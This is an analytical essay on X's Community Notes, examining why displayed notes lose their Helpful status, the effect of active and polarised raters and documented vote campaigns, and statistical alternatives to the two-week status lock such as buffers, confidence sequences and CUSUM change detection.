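Chuai and colleagues conclude that disappearance reflects polarised or strategic rating more than note quality. Their best evidence comes from rerunning X's algorithm without some of the ratings. Their copy of the algorithm matched X's status for 99.8% of notes, so the reconstruction itself is sound.

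The first run removed the ratings that similar and dissimilar raters gave after display. The scores of the lost notes rose substantially, and those of the stable notes fell slightly. The second run removed only the ratings of dissimilar raters. Scores rose again, most of all for the lost notes. Dissimilar raters, who give about one rating in thirteen, therefore have a large effect on whether a note keeps its status.

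The first run is the fairer test because it removes the writer's usual allies as well as opponents. The second run was almost certain to show a rise, because removing a note's critics raises the score of a bad note as well as a good one. Chuai and colleagues also report how much scores changed but not how many of the 13,202 notes would have stayed above the limit, and a note whose score rises from 0.20 to 0.30 would still disappear.

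Neither run shows that the dissimilar raters were wrong. If people who usually disagree with a note's writer reject it, the bridging algorithm is working as intended when it takes the note down, unless they reject it for reasons unrelated to its merits.

#### Were the lost notes any worse?

Chuai and colleagues offer three reasons to think that the notes that lost their status were mostly sound. Earlier studies found that the algorithm selects accurate notes, the overall response after display is positive, and dissimilar raters turned against notes that cite reliable websites.

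The earlier studies looked at displayed notes as a group. If 70% are excellent and 30% doubtful, the group will still look good on average, and the doubtful notes may be the ones that disappear. The positive response after display is open to the objection about crowd size.

The third reason is stronger. Chuai and colleagues used an existing database of website ratings to group the notes by the quality of the sites they cite. After notes were displayed, the dissimilar raters' balance fell by 0.047 for those with high-quality sources. It also fell for notes with left-leaning and politically neutral sources, but showed no clear change for notes with right-leaning ones. People who judged notes only by source reliability would not behave like this.

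However, a note can cite a good source and still be poor. Purnell counted the reasons raters gave for marking human-written notes as not helpful in 2025 and 2026. Raters chose "missing key points" in 49% of these ratings, "note not needed" in 42%, "incorrect" in 32% and missing sources in 26%. A website's reputation cannot show whether a note misses key points or is unnecessary. Raters may also tick "note not needed" because they like the person who wrote the post.

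Chuai and colleagues found that the lost notes had lower helpfulness scores than the stable ones, which is true almost by definition, since X takes notes down when their scores fall. They also found that the lost notes lie further from the centre of the viewpoint axis. This suggests that the lost notes divided people more, but it doesn't show whether the notes were slanted, because a fair note on a divisive subject would also divide people.

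#### Chance and incentives

Some notes would lose their status even without rater bias, a campaign or a backlash. Suppose four in five raters on each side would call a note helpful. In the two-group example from earlier, its score would settle at 0.35, below the 0.40 needed for X to show it. After ten ratings, five from each side, the note needs nine "helpful" ratings to reach 0.40, which happens by chance 38% of the time. After 100 ratings it needs 86, and the probability falls to 8%. X would therefore publish many notes like this early on and take them down as more ratings came in.

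Chuai and colleagues do not estimate how many of the 13,202 losses fit this pattern. Chance probably does not account for all the losses, since it would not explain why the lost notes are more polarised than the rest.

Hostile votes can also have a practical motive. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after X adopted the bridging algorithm in 2022. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, yet contributors split less neatly into two opposing camps. They suggest that newcomers, who must earn points before they can write notes, can earn them more easily by rating notes "not helpful", because a rater needs to find only one flaw, whereas a careful "helpful" rating requires checking the sources.

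This incentive explains negative ratings in general better than it explains those made after publication. Once X shows a note as Helpful, a contributor who wants points should expect that status to last and rate the note as helpful. The incentive might even explain some of the helpful ratings that general raters give after a note is displayed.

A recent case shows that accurate notes can fail because of partisan disagreement. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the count. The Associated Press feed had added his votes 60 seconds after those of some other candidates. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 51 notes that corrected the claim. None became Helpful, and nearly all had enough ratings, but the raters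 did not agree. X never published these notes, so they could not disappear, but disagreement can presumably remove an accurate note as well as keep one from appearing.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Chuai and colleagues draw. A small group of raters who usually disagree with a note's writer contributes heavily to notes losing their status, and the group's hostility is not related to the quality of the sources. It is still unknown whether most of the notes that lost their status were good. Chuai and colleagues say their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

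Independent judges could answer the question about quality by rating a random sample of lost and stable notes without knowing which was which. In a similar test, Bertani and colleagues asked ten evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the new algorithm and half from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant, so a test of lost notes would need a larger sample.

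### How much depends on a few raters

When Nudo and colleagues removed ten raters in their experiment, 4,587 notes lost the status Helpful and 7,768 lost the status Not Helpful. They then repeated the run without the top 100 raters, and then without larger groups, up to the top 10,000.

When the 10,000 most active raters were removed, the Not Helpful list changed the most. Of all the notes that were Not Helpful in either the original run or the new one, only 69% were Not Helpful in both. Nudo and colleagues describe these 10,000 people as about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%. Their other percentages are also a hundred times too small. The correct figure for the ten most active raters is about 0.0008%. The effect is still large for such a small group, but removing 0.8% of raters is a much bigger change than removing 0.007%.

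The most active raters have a lot of influence because they rate so much. One fifth of raters give about four fifths of all ratings. The average rater has given about 140 ratings, while those whom Nudo and colleagues class as extremely active have each given about 4,200 or more. Active raters also return to the same authors. In a sample of posts by authors whose party the researchers could identify, the number of different authors a rater dealt with levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 if raters had chosen at random.

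The most active tenth of raters were also the most polarised, and they leaned Republican. If they were the main cause of lost notes, notes on Republican posts should lose their status more often, because these raters would vote them down. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on Republican posts lost their status less often. The two studies cover different periods and measure political leaning differently, so they do not directly contradict each other, but together they give little support to the idea that a core of Republican-leaning raters causes most of the losses.

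Nudo and colleagues also did not remove the same number of ratings at random, which would show whether notes lose their status because of who the raters are or because there is less data. A note that depended on a few votes from very active raters may fall below the minimum of five ratings once those votes are removed. The result shows that many verdicts are fragile, but not that the ten raters pushed notes in any particular direction, or that notes would flip in practice, since active people's ratings do not disappear all at once.

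### Campaigns against published notes

Journalists have documented two organised efforts to vote down notes that X was already showing. The first is the appeal by the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra over the Jacqueline Kennedy note. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how researchers found this appeal and twenty or more similar ones by searching Telegram for "please rate this community note". Every appeal concerned notes on the channel's own posts. CJR does not report how many of those notes lost their status.

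The second took place during the 2024 British general election. Indicator, a publication that investigates online manipulation, identified five accounts that worked together to protect posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts and wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Notes on these posts lost their status more often than usual. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. It found that some of their objections were right and that some of the notes stayed up.

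Five accounts can be enough to remove a note that has few ratings. In the two-group example, a note with twenty ratings, all "helpful" and half from each group, scores 0.52. If five more people from group B then rate it "not helpful", its score falls to 0.37 and X takes it down. If the note starts with 100 "helpful" ratings, the same five votes lower its score only to 0.48, and it would take 22 such votes to remove it. Notes often have few ratings around the time of publication. In Chuai and colleagues' data, a displayed note received about 32 ratings on average during the eight hours around its first appearance.

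Simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest a similar scale. Indicator reports that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress chosen notes in these simulations by working together. A 20% share is five hostile raters on a note with 25 ratings and 40 on a note with 200.

These campaigns are too small to explain how often notes lose their status overall. Even if every documented appeal on Telegram and every one of the 84 British posts had made a note lose its status, they would account for about a hundred losses, less than 1% of the 13,202 that Chuai and colleagues counted. Other campaigns may have gone unnoticed, particularly in private groups, and nobody has a good estimate of their number.

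According to MediaPost, Bloomberg found that more than 40% of a sample of 2,674 notes about Russia and Ukraine in 2024 disappeared after publication. On posts by Russian officials and state media, 229 of 392 notes (58%) disappeared. It is hard to tell from these rates alone whether there was an organised campaign, because many individual raters who support Russia, or careless notes on a subject that attracts strong feelings, could also produce them.

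## What errors does a two-week lock make permanent?

The lock stops a late campaign from removing an old note, but it also stops anyone from correcting a status that is wrong on day 14. This may leave a sound note hidden or a poor one visible. A note that was right when it locked may become wrong when the facts change. A few people who rated just before the deadline may also have decided a note's status.

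### Sound notes that stay hidden

Nearly nine in ten notes lock as Needs More Ratings, and that share has barely changed since 2024. Figures from Stewart and colleagues give 88% for notes written between September 2024 and June 2025, nearly all of which had locked when they collected the data. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, covers notes up to June 2026 and puts the share at 87.1%, with 9.4% Helpful. Purnell's totals for the six months to March 2026 give 86% to 88%.

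It may still have risen for notes written by people. Arjmandi-Lari and her co-authors say that a few AI writers now produce most of the Helpful notes, while people publish far fewer than they did at the peak.

Most of these locked notes are not errors. In some, the writer argues that a post needs no note, and others duplicate a better note on the same post. But a large share of the notes that deserved to appear may still have been left out. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared.

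Many of these notes lacked agreement rather than ratings, despite the name of the status. X's data contains 184 million ratings, about 84 per note. The 51 notes correcting the claim about Spencer Pratt's vote count, for example, had ratings but no agreement. The posts that made the claim had about 25 million views. DiResta downloaded the data on 10 June 2026, before any of the notes was two weeks old, so some could still have become Helpful. Any that did not would have stayed hidden after the lock, although county records, the Associated Press and a federal prosecutor all contradicted the claim.

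A real shortage of ratings is more likely in small language communities. Stewart and colleagues found 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, and in 42 of them no note became Helpful. Even among the larger languages, the share of notes still at Needs More Ratings ranged from 75% in Serbian to 93% in Polish.

Suppose a sound note in one of these languages has four ratings on day 14, all "helpful". X requires five, so the note locks as Needs More Ratings. Over the next three weeks, eight more people rate it "helpful", bringing the total to six from each of the two groups in the earlier examples. Its score would be 0.52, above the threshold of 0.40, but it can no longer appear.

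Removing the lock would not help many such notes unless X also sent raters to them. According to the Community Notes guide to the "Needs Your Help" tab, the criteria for choosing notes include how recent the post is, sometimes measured in hours, and how many more likes and reposts it is expected to get. A note on a month-old post scores badly on both.

Some notes do seem to gain agreement late. Fortune (2025) reports a study by the research institute DDIA, which found that the average time for a note to go live fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a far shorter time, 15 hours. The average could not be 14 days if every note counted had to qualify within 14 days of its creation, so either many of the notes escaped the lock or the institute measured the time differently. The average also does not show how many sound notes a two-week limit excludes,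 because a few notes that appeared months late would raise it sharply.

### Poor notes that stay on display

Suppose a post shows a flooded street, and a note says the photograph dates from 2019. The note gets its tenth rating on day 13. All ten ratings are "helpful", five from each group, so the note scores 0.52, appears the same day and locks as Helpful a day later. The photographer then publishes the original file, which dates from this year. Another 90 people rate the note, 45 from each group, and only 30 of them call it helpful. Its score falls to zero, but X still shows it because its status is locked.

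Plain factual mistakes of this kind are probably uncommon. Arjmandi-Lari and her co-authors cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes on COVID-19 to be accurate. An accurate note can still omit something important, so the share of poor notes on display is probably higher than 3%. Most weak notes also have more than a day to be taken off display before the lock.

A writer can still delete a locked note. According to *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an older page of X's Community Notes guide, a deleted note's status still counts in the writer's record. X adopted this rule so that writers could not erase their failures, but a writer who withdraws a mistaken note rated Helpful also keeps the credit for it.

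### Notes that go out of date

Contributors already worry about this. In a September 2024 note preserved by Birdwatch Archive, one contributor objected to another's proposed note because it showed a ranking that would change: "So it won't remain factual."

Suppose a post in March claims that a city has the highest rents in the country. A note corrects it, citing the housing agency's latest figures, which rank the city fourth, and locks as Helpful. In May the agency publishes new figures that put the city first. Because the note is locked, anyone who finds the post in June will still see a correction that is now wrong.

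Raters did nothing wrong here, and neither a longer delay nor a larger crowd in March would have prevented the error. Part of the remedy is to word notes more precisely, since "fourth in the agency's figures for February" would have remained true. X could also let the text change. DiResta describes an AI tool on X that drafts notes for experienced contributors to edit together. One of its notes on the Pratt claim at first supported the rumour and later gave the correct account. However, editing could leave a locked status attached to words that nobody had rated.

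### Verdicts that depend on the last few raters

Two notes can receive identical ratings and lock with different statuses. Suppose each has 20 ratings from group A and 20 from group B, and 18 people in each group rate it helpful. Both notes score 0.43 and are on display. Three more people from group B then rate each note "not helpful", which lowers its score to 0.38, below the 0.39 threshold at which a note loses its status. If they rate the first note on day 13 and the second on day 15, the first locks as Needs More Ratings and the second stays on display permanently.

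Anyone can work out the deadline from the time a note was created, so a group could hold back its votes until the last hours, when opponents have little time to respond. The Telegram appeal against the Jacqueline Kennedy note came soon after the note appeared rather than near the deadline. The note's status was still Needs More Ratings when Columbia Journalism Review reported on it. If the appeal caused that status, the channel's subscribers had to keep the note there for only two weeks before the lock made it permanent.

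### How a wrong status affects a contributor's standing

X uses the final statuses of notes to decide whose ratings count. In the older guide, Community Notes defines a rater's helpfulness score as:

(s − 10h) / t

Here *t* is the number of the person's valid ratings, *s* is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and *h* is the number of notes that the person called helpful although raters widely marked them as harassment or abuse. A rating is valid only if the person gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a verdict, and the note ended up Helpful or Not Helpful. X uses this score for the 66% filter, which leaves anyone below 0.66 out of the second round of scoring.

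Suppose 14 of a contributor's 20 valid ratings matched, giving her a score of 0.70. She then rates two poor notes "not helpful" in their first hours, and both lock as Helpful. Her score falls to 14 out of 22, or 0.64, and X stops counting her ratings in the second round on every note, including notes it has yet to score. Meanwhile, the people who approved the two poor notes gain credit. If later raters had been able to return those notes to Needs More Ratings, neither would have counted and she would still be at 0.70.

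A sound note that locks as Needs More Ratings harms its early supporters less than one that locks as Not Helpful. They lose the credit they would have earned, but X does not penalise them. Most notes end as Needs More Ratings, though, and do not count towards a contributor's record. That record may therefore rest on a small part of their work, so each wrong verdict affects it more.

The 48-hour limit stops people from improving their scores by rating old notes whose status they already know. It also means that people who rate on day 13 can change the status X uses to judge the early raters, without having their own ratings judged against it.

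Writers have more to lose when a note stays hidden. Under the older rules, X also ignores a contributor's ratings if they have written fewer than five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. Someone with five Helpful notes and one Not Helpful note just qualifies, but would not if one of the five had locked as Needs More Ratings. Stewart and colleagues add that Top Writers, who can write notes on images and videos and see requests from users, need at least 4% of their notes to be Helpful. A Top Writer with four Helpful notes out of 100 would lose that status if one of the four had stayed hidden.

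### The case for a final verdict

X's defenders can reply that little of this matters, because most people see a post long before its notes lock. Nudo and colleagues say that most posts get most of their attention within about 72 hours. This is a good answer to complaints about harm to readers, since restoring a sound note or removing a poor one in its fifth week would help few people.

But the same fact weakens the case for a lock, since a status change that nobody sees does little harm either. The reply also fails when a post resurfaces months later, such as an old claim about an election that spreads again before the next one. It does not address contributors' standing, because a wrong status affects a rater's score equally however many people saw the note.

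Another argument for the lock is that X needs a final status to check contributors' ratings against. Without one, a newcomer could earn the right to write notes and then lose it because an old note's status had changed. This is the strongest reason for fixing a date, but X could judge raters by the status on day 14 and still let the status shown to readers change.

There is less evidence that contributors need a final verdict to stay motivated. Arjmandi-Lari and her co-authors compared people whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those who scored just below it. About 69% of those below the threshold went on to write another note. Publication appeared to raise that figure by 9.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 3.3-point fall to a 23.5-point rise. They also report that contributions dropped to 57% of their usual range during a short breakdown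 in May 2025, when X showed no notes. Both findings are about whether a note appears, not whether contributors care that its status can later change.

The last argument is that open-ended voting rewards the most persistent. A contributor has only one rating per note, so a persistent group has to find new people to vote. In the earlier two-group example, it took 22 hostile votes from one side to remove a note with 100 "helpful" ratings. A group that might not find 22 people in two weeks could probably find them in two years. The most active raters also return to the same authors, so notes on a favourite politician's posts would face the same opponents year after year.

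That argument holds well for old notes but is weaker for new ones, because the small group that supplies most ratings is already active in the first two weeks. Nudo and colleagues measured how unequally raters share the work with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 if one person does everything. The coefficient has been between 0.78 and 0.81 every year since 2022. A deadline limits how long these people can influence a note's status, but it gives an advantage to whoever is active just before it. It also helps a group that wants to keep a sound note hidden, since the group has to block agreement only until then.

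### Checking locked statuses against a fresh run

The best evidence on the lock would come from re-scoring old notes and comparing the results with their locked statuses. Two studies have come close. Nudo and colleagues switched the lock off to see how much the results depend on the most active raters, but they compared their runs only with one another, not with the statuses on X. Their figures still suggest a gap. With every rating included, the code rated 152,565 of more than 2.2 million notes Helpful, or about 7%, while the other counts put the share on X at 8% to 10%. If these shares were comparable, scoring without the lock would have left tens of thousands fewer notes rated Helpful. They may not be, because the counts cover different periods and the researchers could not reproduce every feature of the live system.

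The other study, by Arjmandi-Lari and her co-authors, suggests the opposite. They recalculated scores from all the ratings that notes had received and compared them with the recorded statuses. They report no Helpful note with a score below 0.40, which would mean that late ratings had undermined none of the locked Helpful notes. That is hard to accept as an exact result, because X's buffer lets a note stay Helpful with a score as low as 0.39.

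They also found notes with the status Needs More Ratings that scored above 0.40. Some of these may be sound notes that won agreement after the lock. Others may have faced a higher threshold or lacked two shared reasons for the verdict. The researchers do not give the notes' number or age, because they were studying whether publication keeps writers in the programme.

The ratings and code that X publishes would settle the matter. A researcher could take notes that are at least six months old, leave out those from models exempt from the lock, and score them in two ways:

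- with the lock off and every rating included;
- with the lock off and only the ratings from each note's first two weeks.

The two-week run and the run that includes late ratings should use the same version of the code and the same estimates of raters' viewpoints, so that any difference between them comes from the late ratings. If the two-week run differs from the locked status, the cause is something else, such as a change in the scoring code. Without the two-week run, a researcher could mistake X's revisions for a change in raters' opinions.

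A changed status does not show which verdict is better, so independent judges would also have to rate a random sample of the notes whose status changed, again blind. For notes that were on display, they should also record whether the note was accurate on the day it locked, to separate poor notes from outdated ones.

The result would count against the lock if many statuses changed and the judges clearly preferred the new ones. If they preferred the new status for 700 of 1,000 changed notes, reopening would correct 700 errors and introduce 300. If they preferred it for only 500, reopening would introduce as many errors as it corrected, and statuses would start flipping again. The case for the lock would be even stronger if most changes followed sudden bursts of votes from one side. The researcher could also recalculate raters' helpfulness scores from the new statuses and count how many people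 cross the 0.66 threshold.

This test would miss many of the sound notes that lacked ratings. Contributors have little reason to rate a note whose status cannot change, and X seldom directs them to old posts, so few of these notes get the late ratings that could make them Helpful. Finding them would require new ratings from both sides for a random sample of notes locked at Needs More Ratings. Notes from the exempt models are easier to study because they stay open, so a researcher can count how many become Helpful after day 14. However, they cover particular topics and newer communities, so the rate for other notes could be quite different.

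## How do a lock, a buffer and scheduled re-scoring compare on the same example?

An invented note allows an exact comparison of the rules because its true support is known in advance. True support is the helpfulness score the note would get from an unlimited number of representative raters. For a real note, researchers can only estimate it.

The invented note has a true support of 0.41, and the threshold for Helpful is 0.40. Each week the platform collects a new batch of ratings and computes a score from that batch alone. The score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, independent from week to week, so about two thirds of the weekly scores lie between 0.39 and 0.43.

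The note should be Helpful all year, so every flip is noise and every week at Needs More Ratings is a mistake. A support of 0.41 makes this a hard case. At 0.46, the note would flip only about once in seven years, even under the simplest rule.

### A year in which nothing changes

Under the simplest rule, the status follows the latest reading. A reading falls below the 0.40 threshold if its error is below −0.01, which is half a standard deviation below zero and has a probability of 0.309. The status flips when two successive readings fall on different sides of the threshold. The chance of this in any week is 2 × 0.691 × 0.309 = 0.427, or about 22 flips a year. The note has the wrong status 31% of the time.

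With a buffer, the note's present status also matters, so the calculation needs a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and on chance. The weekly chance of gaining the status is *a*, and the weekly chance of losing it is *b*. In the long run gains and losses must balance, so the note is Helpful for a share a / (a + b) of the time, and:

flips per week = 2ab / (a + b)

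The buffer leaves *a* at 0.691, since the note still needs a reading of 0.40 to become Helpful. It changes only *b*:

- With a buffer of 0.01, the size X uses, the note loses its status at readings below 0.39. That is one standard deviation below its support, so *b* is 0.159, and the note flips about 13 times a year.
- With a buffer of 0.04, the note loses its status at readings below 0.36. That is two and a half standard deviations below, so *b* is 0.0062, and the note flips about 0.6 times a year.

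The wider buffer is four times as wide as the narrower one and removes about 95% of the remaining flips, because large errors are much rarer than small ones.

Engineers use the same model for factory alarms, where they call the buffer a deadband. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, by Adnan, Izadi and Chen, also analyses a "delay-timer", which changes the state only after several readings in a row cross the limit. In their example, a timer of four readings cut the rate of false alarms from 25% to under 3%, but raised the average delay in noticing a real fault from 0.2 readings to 5. If the invented note's status changed only after three readings in a row on the other side of 0.40, it would flip about 1.9 times a year.

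Suppose the platform instead averages the first two weekly readings, sets the status from that average and locks it. Averaging two independent readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.02 / √2 = 0.014, so the average has a 0.24 chance of falling below 0.40. The status never flips, but in about one case in four the note stays at Needs More Ratings permanently even though its support is above the threshold. X's own lock is less strict because a status on X can change during the first two weeks.

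Scheduled re-scoring uses more data for each decision. If the platform sets the status once a quarter from the average of the last 13 readings, the standard deviation of that average is 0.02 / √13 = 0.0055. The chance of a wrong status is 3.6% at each review, and the note flips about 0.3 times a year. But the note has no verdict for its first 13 weeks, which would make the method useless for a post that most people see within three days.

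### After support falls

If the true support falls to 0.37 while the note is Helpful, the correct status becomes Needs More Ratings, and the platform should take the note down quickly.

Without a buffer, the note nearly always comes down at the next reading. With the 0.04 buffer, each weekly reading has a 0.309 chance of being below 0.36, so the average wait is 1 / 0.309 = 3.2 weeks. Adnan and colleagues' formula, which allows for the small chance that the status had already changed, gives almost the same result. With the lock, the note stays up permanently.

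The delay under quarterly re-scoring depends on when the fall happens. If it comes just after a review, the note will certainly lose its status at the next one, 13 weeks later. If it comes three weeks before a review, the quarterly average combines ten readings around 0.41 with three around 0.37 and is close to 0.401. The note then has a 44% chance of losing its status at that review, and otherwise keeps it for another 13 weeks. The delay averages about 10 weeks and is between 3 and 16 weeks in more than nine cases out of ten.

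The table also includes a moving average rule. The platform averages the latest 13 readings, as in the quarterly review, but every week.

| Rule | Flips a year at 0.41 | Wrong status at 0.41 | Weeks to take the note down after the fall | Flips a year at 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly reading, no buffer | 22 | 31% of the time | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Weekly reading, 0.01 buffer | 13 | 19% of the time | 1.2 | 6.4 |
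| Weekly reading, 0.04 buffer | 0.6 | 0.9% of the time | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Three weekly readings in a row | 1.9 | 12% of the time | 3.1 | Almost none |
| Lock after two weeks | 0 | 24% of such notes, permanently | Never | 0 |
| 13-week average, checked weekly | 1.3 | 3.6% of the time | Just under 4 | Almost none |
| 13-week average, checked quarterly | 0.3 | 3.6% of the time | 3 to 16, average 10 | Almost none |

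If support never moved, the wide buffer would be the best rule in the table, and it also responds to the fall within about three weeks. But after the fall, support is 0.37, which lies inside the buffer between 0.36 and 0.40. The note therefore regains its status whenever random variation pushes a reading up to 0.40, then keeps it for about three weeks. Its status keeps flipping almost six times a year.

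The wide buffer does worse when support falls less. At a support of 0.385 the note should not be Helpful, but it would have that status about two thirds of the time. The buffer favours the Helpful status, whereas Wojcik and colleagues designed the algorithm to err on the side of not showing a note. A platform could centre the buffer on the threshold, so that a note needs 0.42 to gain the status and loses it below 0.38, but good notes would then take longer to appear.

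Only the quarterly rule and the two rules that use several weekly readings give a steady status both before and after the fall, because they reduce the error. The buffer ignores small movements but leaves the error unchanged.

The two rules based on a 13-week average are equally accurate on any given date. The note flips more than four times as often with weekly checks as with quarterly ones, because an average that stays near 0.40 has 52 chances a year to cross that threshold instead of four. However, weekly checks detect the fall about six weeks sooner.

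### Why repeated checks produce false crossings

Statisticians call the underlying problem optional stopping. A test designed for one look at the data has a known chance of error, but the chance is much higher if someone looks repeatedly and acts on the first striking result.

The same thing happens with the invented note if the platform averages all the readings since the start, which makes the score more accurate every week. The chance that this average is below 0.40 is 3.6% in week 13 and less than 0.02% in week 52, but the chance that it is below 0.40 in at least one week is 47%. Most of that risk comes in the first few weeks, when there is little data to average. A platform that permanently removed the note at the first score below 0.40 would be wrong almost half the time, even though its data by the end of the year would clearly support keeping the note.

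The problem is familiar from online A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and compares the results. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe a test in which both versions were the same. The dashboard still showed a significant difference at one point, and a user watching it continuously could have stopped the test there. At 10,000 users, repeated checking can more than double the rate of false positives. If the test has no time limit, someone who waits for a significant result is certain to find one eventually, even though there is no difference.

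*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, describes forbidding early looks at the data as the current solution, but says nobody can enforce this because people naturally want to look at data as they arrive. A ban is even less practical for a crowd rating, since the platform publishes the status and readers see every change. The remaining choices are to look only on fixed dates, as in quarterly re-scoring, or to use a method that allows repeated looks.

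### A margin of error that allows repeated looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) explains how to build one from an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of this measure is at most 1 whenever the researcher stops. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the researcher looks. At each sample size, the interval contains the values for which the measure has not yet reached 20.

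Johari and colleagues use one such measure, which compares how well the data fit the hypothesis with how well they fit a range of alternatives. For readings with a known error of 0.02, and with alternatives spread around the hypothesis by the same amount, it gives an interval after *n* readings of:

average ± 0.02 × √( 2(n + 1) / n² × ln( √(n + 1) / α ) )

Here α is the accepted chance of error, 0.05 for a 95% sequence.

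| Readings | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 0.028 | ± 0.046 |
| 13 | ± 0.011 | ± 0.017 |
| 52 | ± 0.005 | ± 0.009 |

The confidence sequence has wider intervals because it stays valid however often one checks the results. If each average equalled the true support of 0.41, the ordinary interval would lie wholly above 0.40 after 16 weeks and the confidence sequence after 40 weeks. Neither could confirm the status within two weeks, when the lock in the example fixes it.

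Instead of choosing a date to lock a note, a platform could use a confidence sequence and wait until the whole interval lay on one side of the threshold. Notes with a support of 0.60 or 0.10 would lock within weeks, and only borderline notes would stay open for long. Molitor and colleagues found a similar saving in survey experiments that ask people to choose between invented profiles, such as two political candidates. Their simulated experiments often stopped early more than half the time, and the average reduction in sample size was often above 25%. They also describe a rule that stops once the interval is narrow enough, whichever side of the threshold it is on. For crowd ratings, this rule would end the wait for notes exactly at the threshold.

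The same tool gives a reopening trigger, a condition, set in advance, for re-scoring a locked verdict. The platform locks the note as Helpful, keeps collecting ratings and reopens the verdict only if the whole interval falls below 0.40. If true support never drops below 0.40, the chance of ever reopening the verdict is at most 5%.

#### Checks with an end date

A confidence sequence stays valid forever, but most platforms don't need that. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) develops intervals that stay valid for any number of looks between a starting point and a fixed end, but not after it. The end is a multiple Δ of the starting sample. If the platform starts looking at week 13 and stops at week 52, Δ is 4. With Δ equal to 1, the method gives the ordinary interval, and with no limit it has the same guarantee as a confidence sequence. For values in between, the intervals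 are narrower than those of a confidence sequence because the 5% chance of error covers only a limited period.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith present two main versions, one tighter for most of the period and the other tighter at the end. They correspond to two designs from the 1970s, by Pocock and by O'Brien and Fleming, which allow a small number of looks on dates set in advance, such as four quarterly reviews over one year. For a verdict that will lock after a year, the version that is tighter at the end seems better, because a mistake in the final decision lasts longest.

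### Detecting a change

A confidence sequence assumes that the true value stays the same, so it is poorly suited to detecting a change. Suppose that the invented note's support is 0.41 for a year and then falls to 0.37, and that every reading equals the true support. An average over the whole period takes 18 weeks after the fall to drop below 0.40, because it still includes the old readings. The confidence sequence takes 38 weeks before its whole interval is below 0.40. A new sequence started on the day of the fall would take only five weeks, but the platform does not know when the fall took place.

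Change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field, beginning with two classic methods. The Shewhart chart compares each new reading with a fixed limit and ignores earlier readings, as the 0.04 buffer does while the note is Helpful. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method adds up the evidence from successive readings, so it can detect a fall that no single reading would show.

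To apply CUSUM, the platform chooses a normal level and a lower level that it wants to detect. For each reading it calculates how much better the lower level explains the result, using the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For levels of 0.41 and 0.37 and an error of 0.02, this works out at 100 × (0.39 − reading). The running total is:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 100 × (0.39 − reading))

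The neutral point, 0.39, lies halfway between the two levels. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the halfway point as the best choice for detecting a shift of a particular size. A reading of 0.37 adds 2 to the total, and a reading of 0.41 subtracts 2. The total never goes below zero, so a year of good readings cannot offset a later fall.

Suppose the platform reopens the verdict when the total reaches 5, and six weekly readings are 0.42, 0.38, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.38. The total goes 0, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 5, so the platform reopens the verdict after the sixth reading. With the 0.04 buffer, the note would keep its status because no reading is below 0.36.

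By a standard approximation, this rule detects the fall from 0.41 to 0.37 in about three weeks, as quickly as the wide buffer. While support stays at 0.41, it produces a false alarm about once in 14 years, whereas the wide buffer takes down a sound note about once in three years.

A false alarm also does less harm under CUSUM if it only leads to a new score. If the platform then averages four new weeks of readings, a note whose support is still 0.41 has a 16% chance of losing its status. A note at 0.37 would almost certainly lose it, about seven weeks after its support fell. A second running total that tracks rises in support would correct the lock's other mistake by reopening notes wrongly locked at Needs More Ratings. This would take about three weeks for a note with support of 0.41.

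#### The limit on speed

Xie and colleagues show the trade-off between false alarms and delay with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 readings after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change sooner but gave a false alarm at reading 112.

Better design cannot remove this trade-off. When false alarms are rare, the average delay of any method is at least roughly:

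ln(average time between false alarms) / D

D measures how much information one reading gives about the change. For normally distributed errors, it is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. The fall from 0.41 to 0.37 is two standard deviations, so D is 2. If the platform accepts one false alarm in ten years, or 520 weeks, the minimum delay is about the natural log of 520 divided by D, which is 6.25 / 2, or about three weeks.

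For a fall from 0.41 to 0.395, D is only 0.28, and the minimum delay is about 22 weeks. This fall crosses the threshold, as the larger one does, so the correct status changes in both cases. To detect such a small fall within a month, a platform would have to accept frequent false alarms or collect many more ratings each week. The CUSUM rule above, which is tuned to a larger fall, would take about half a year.

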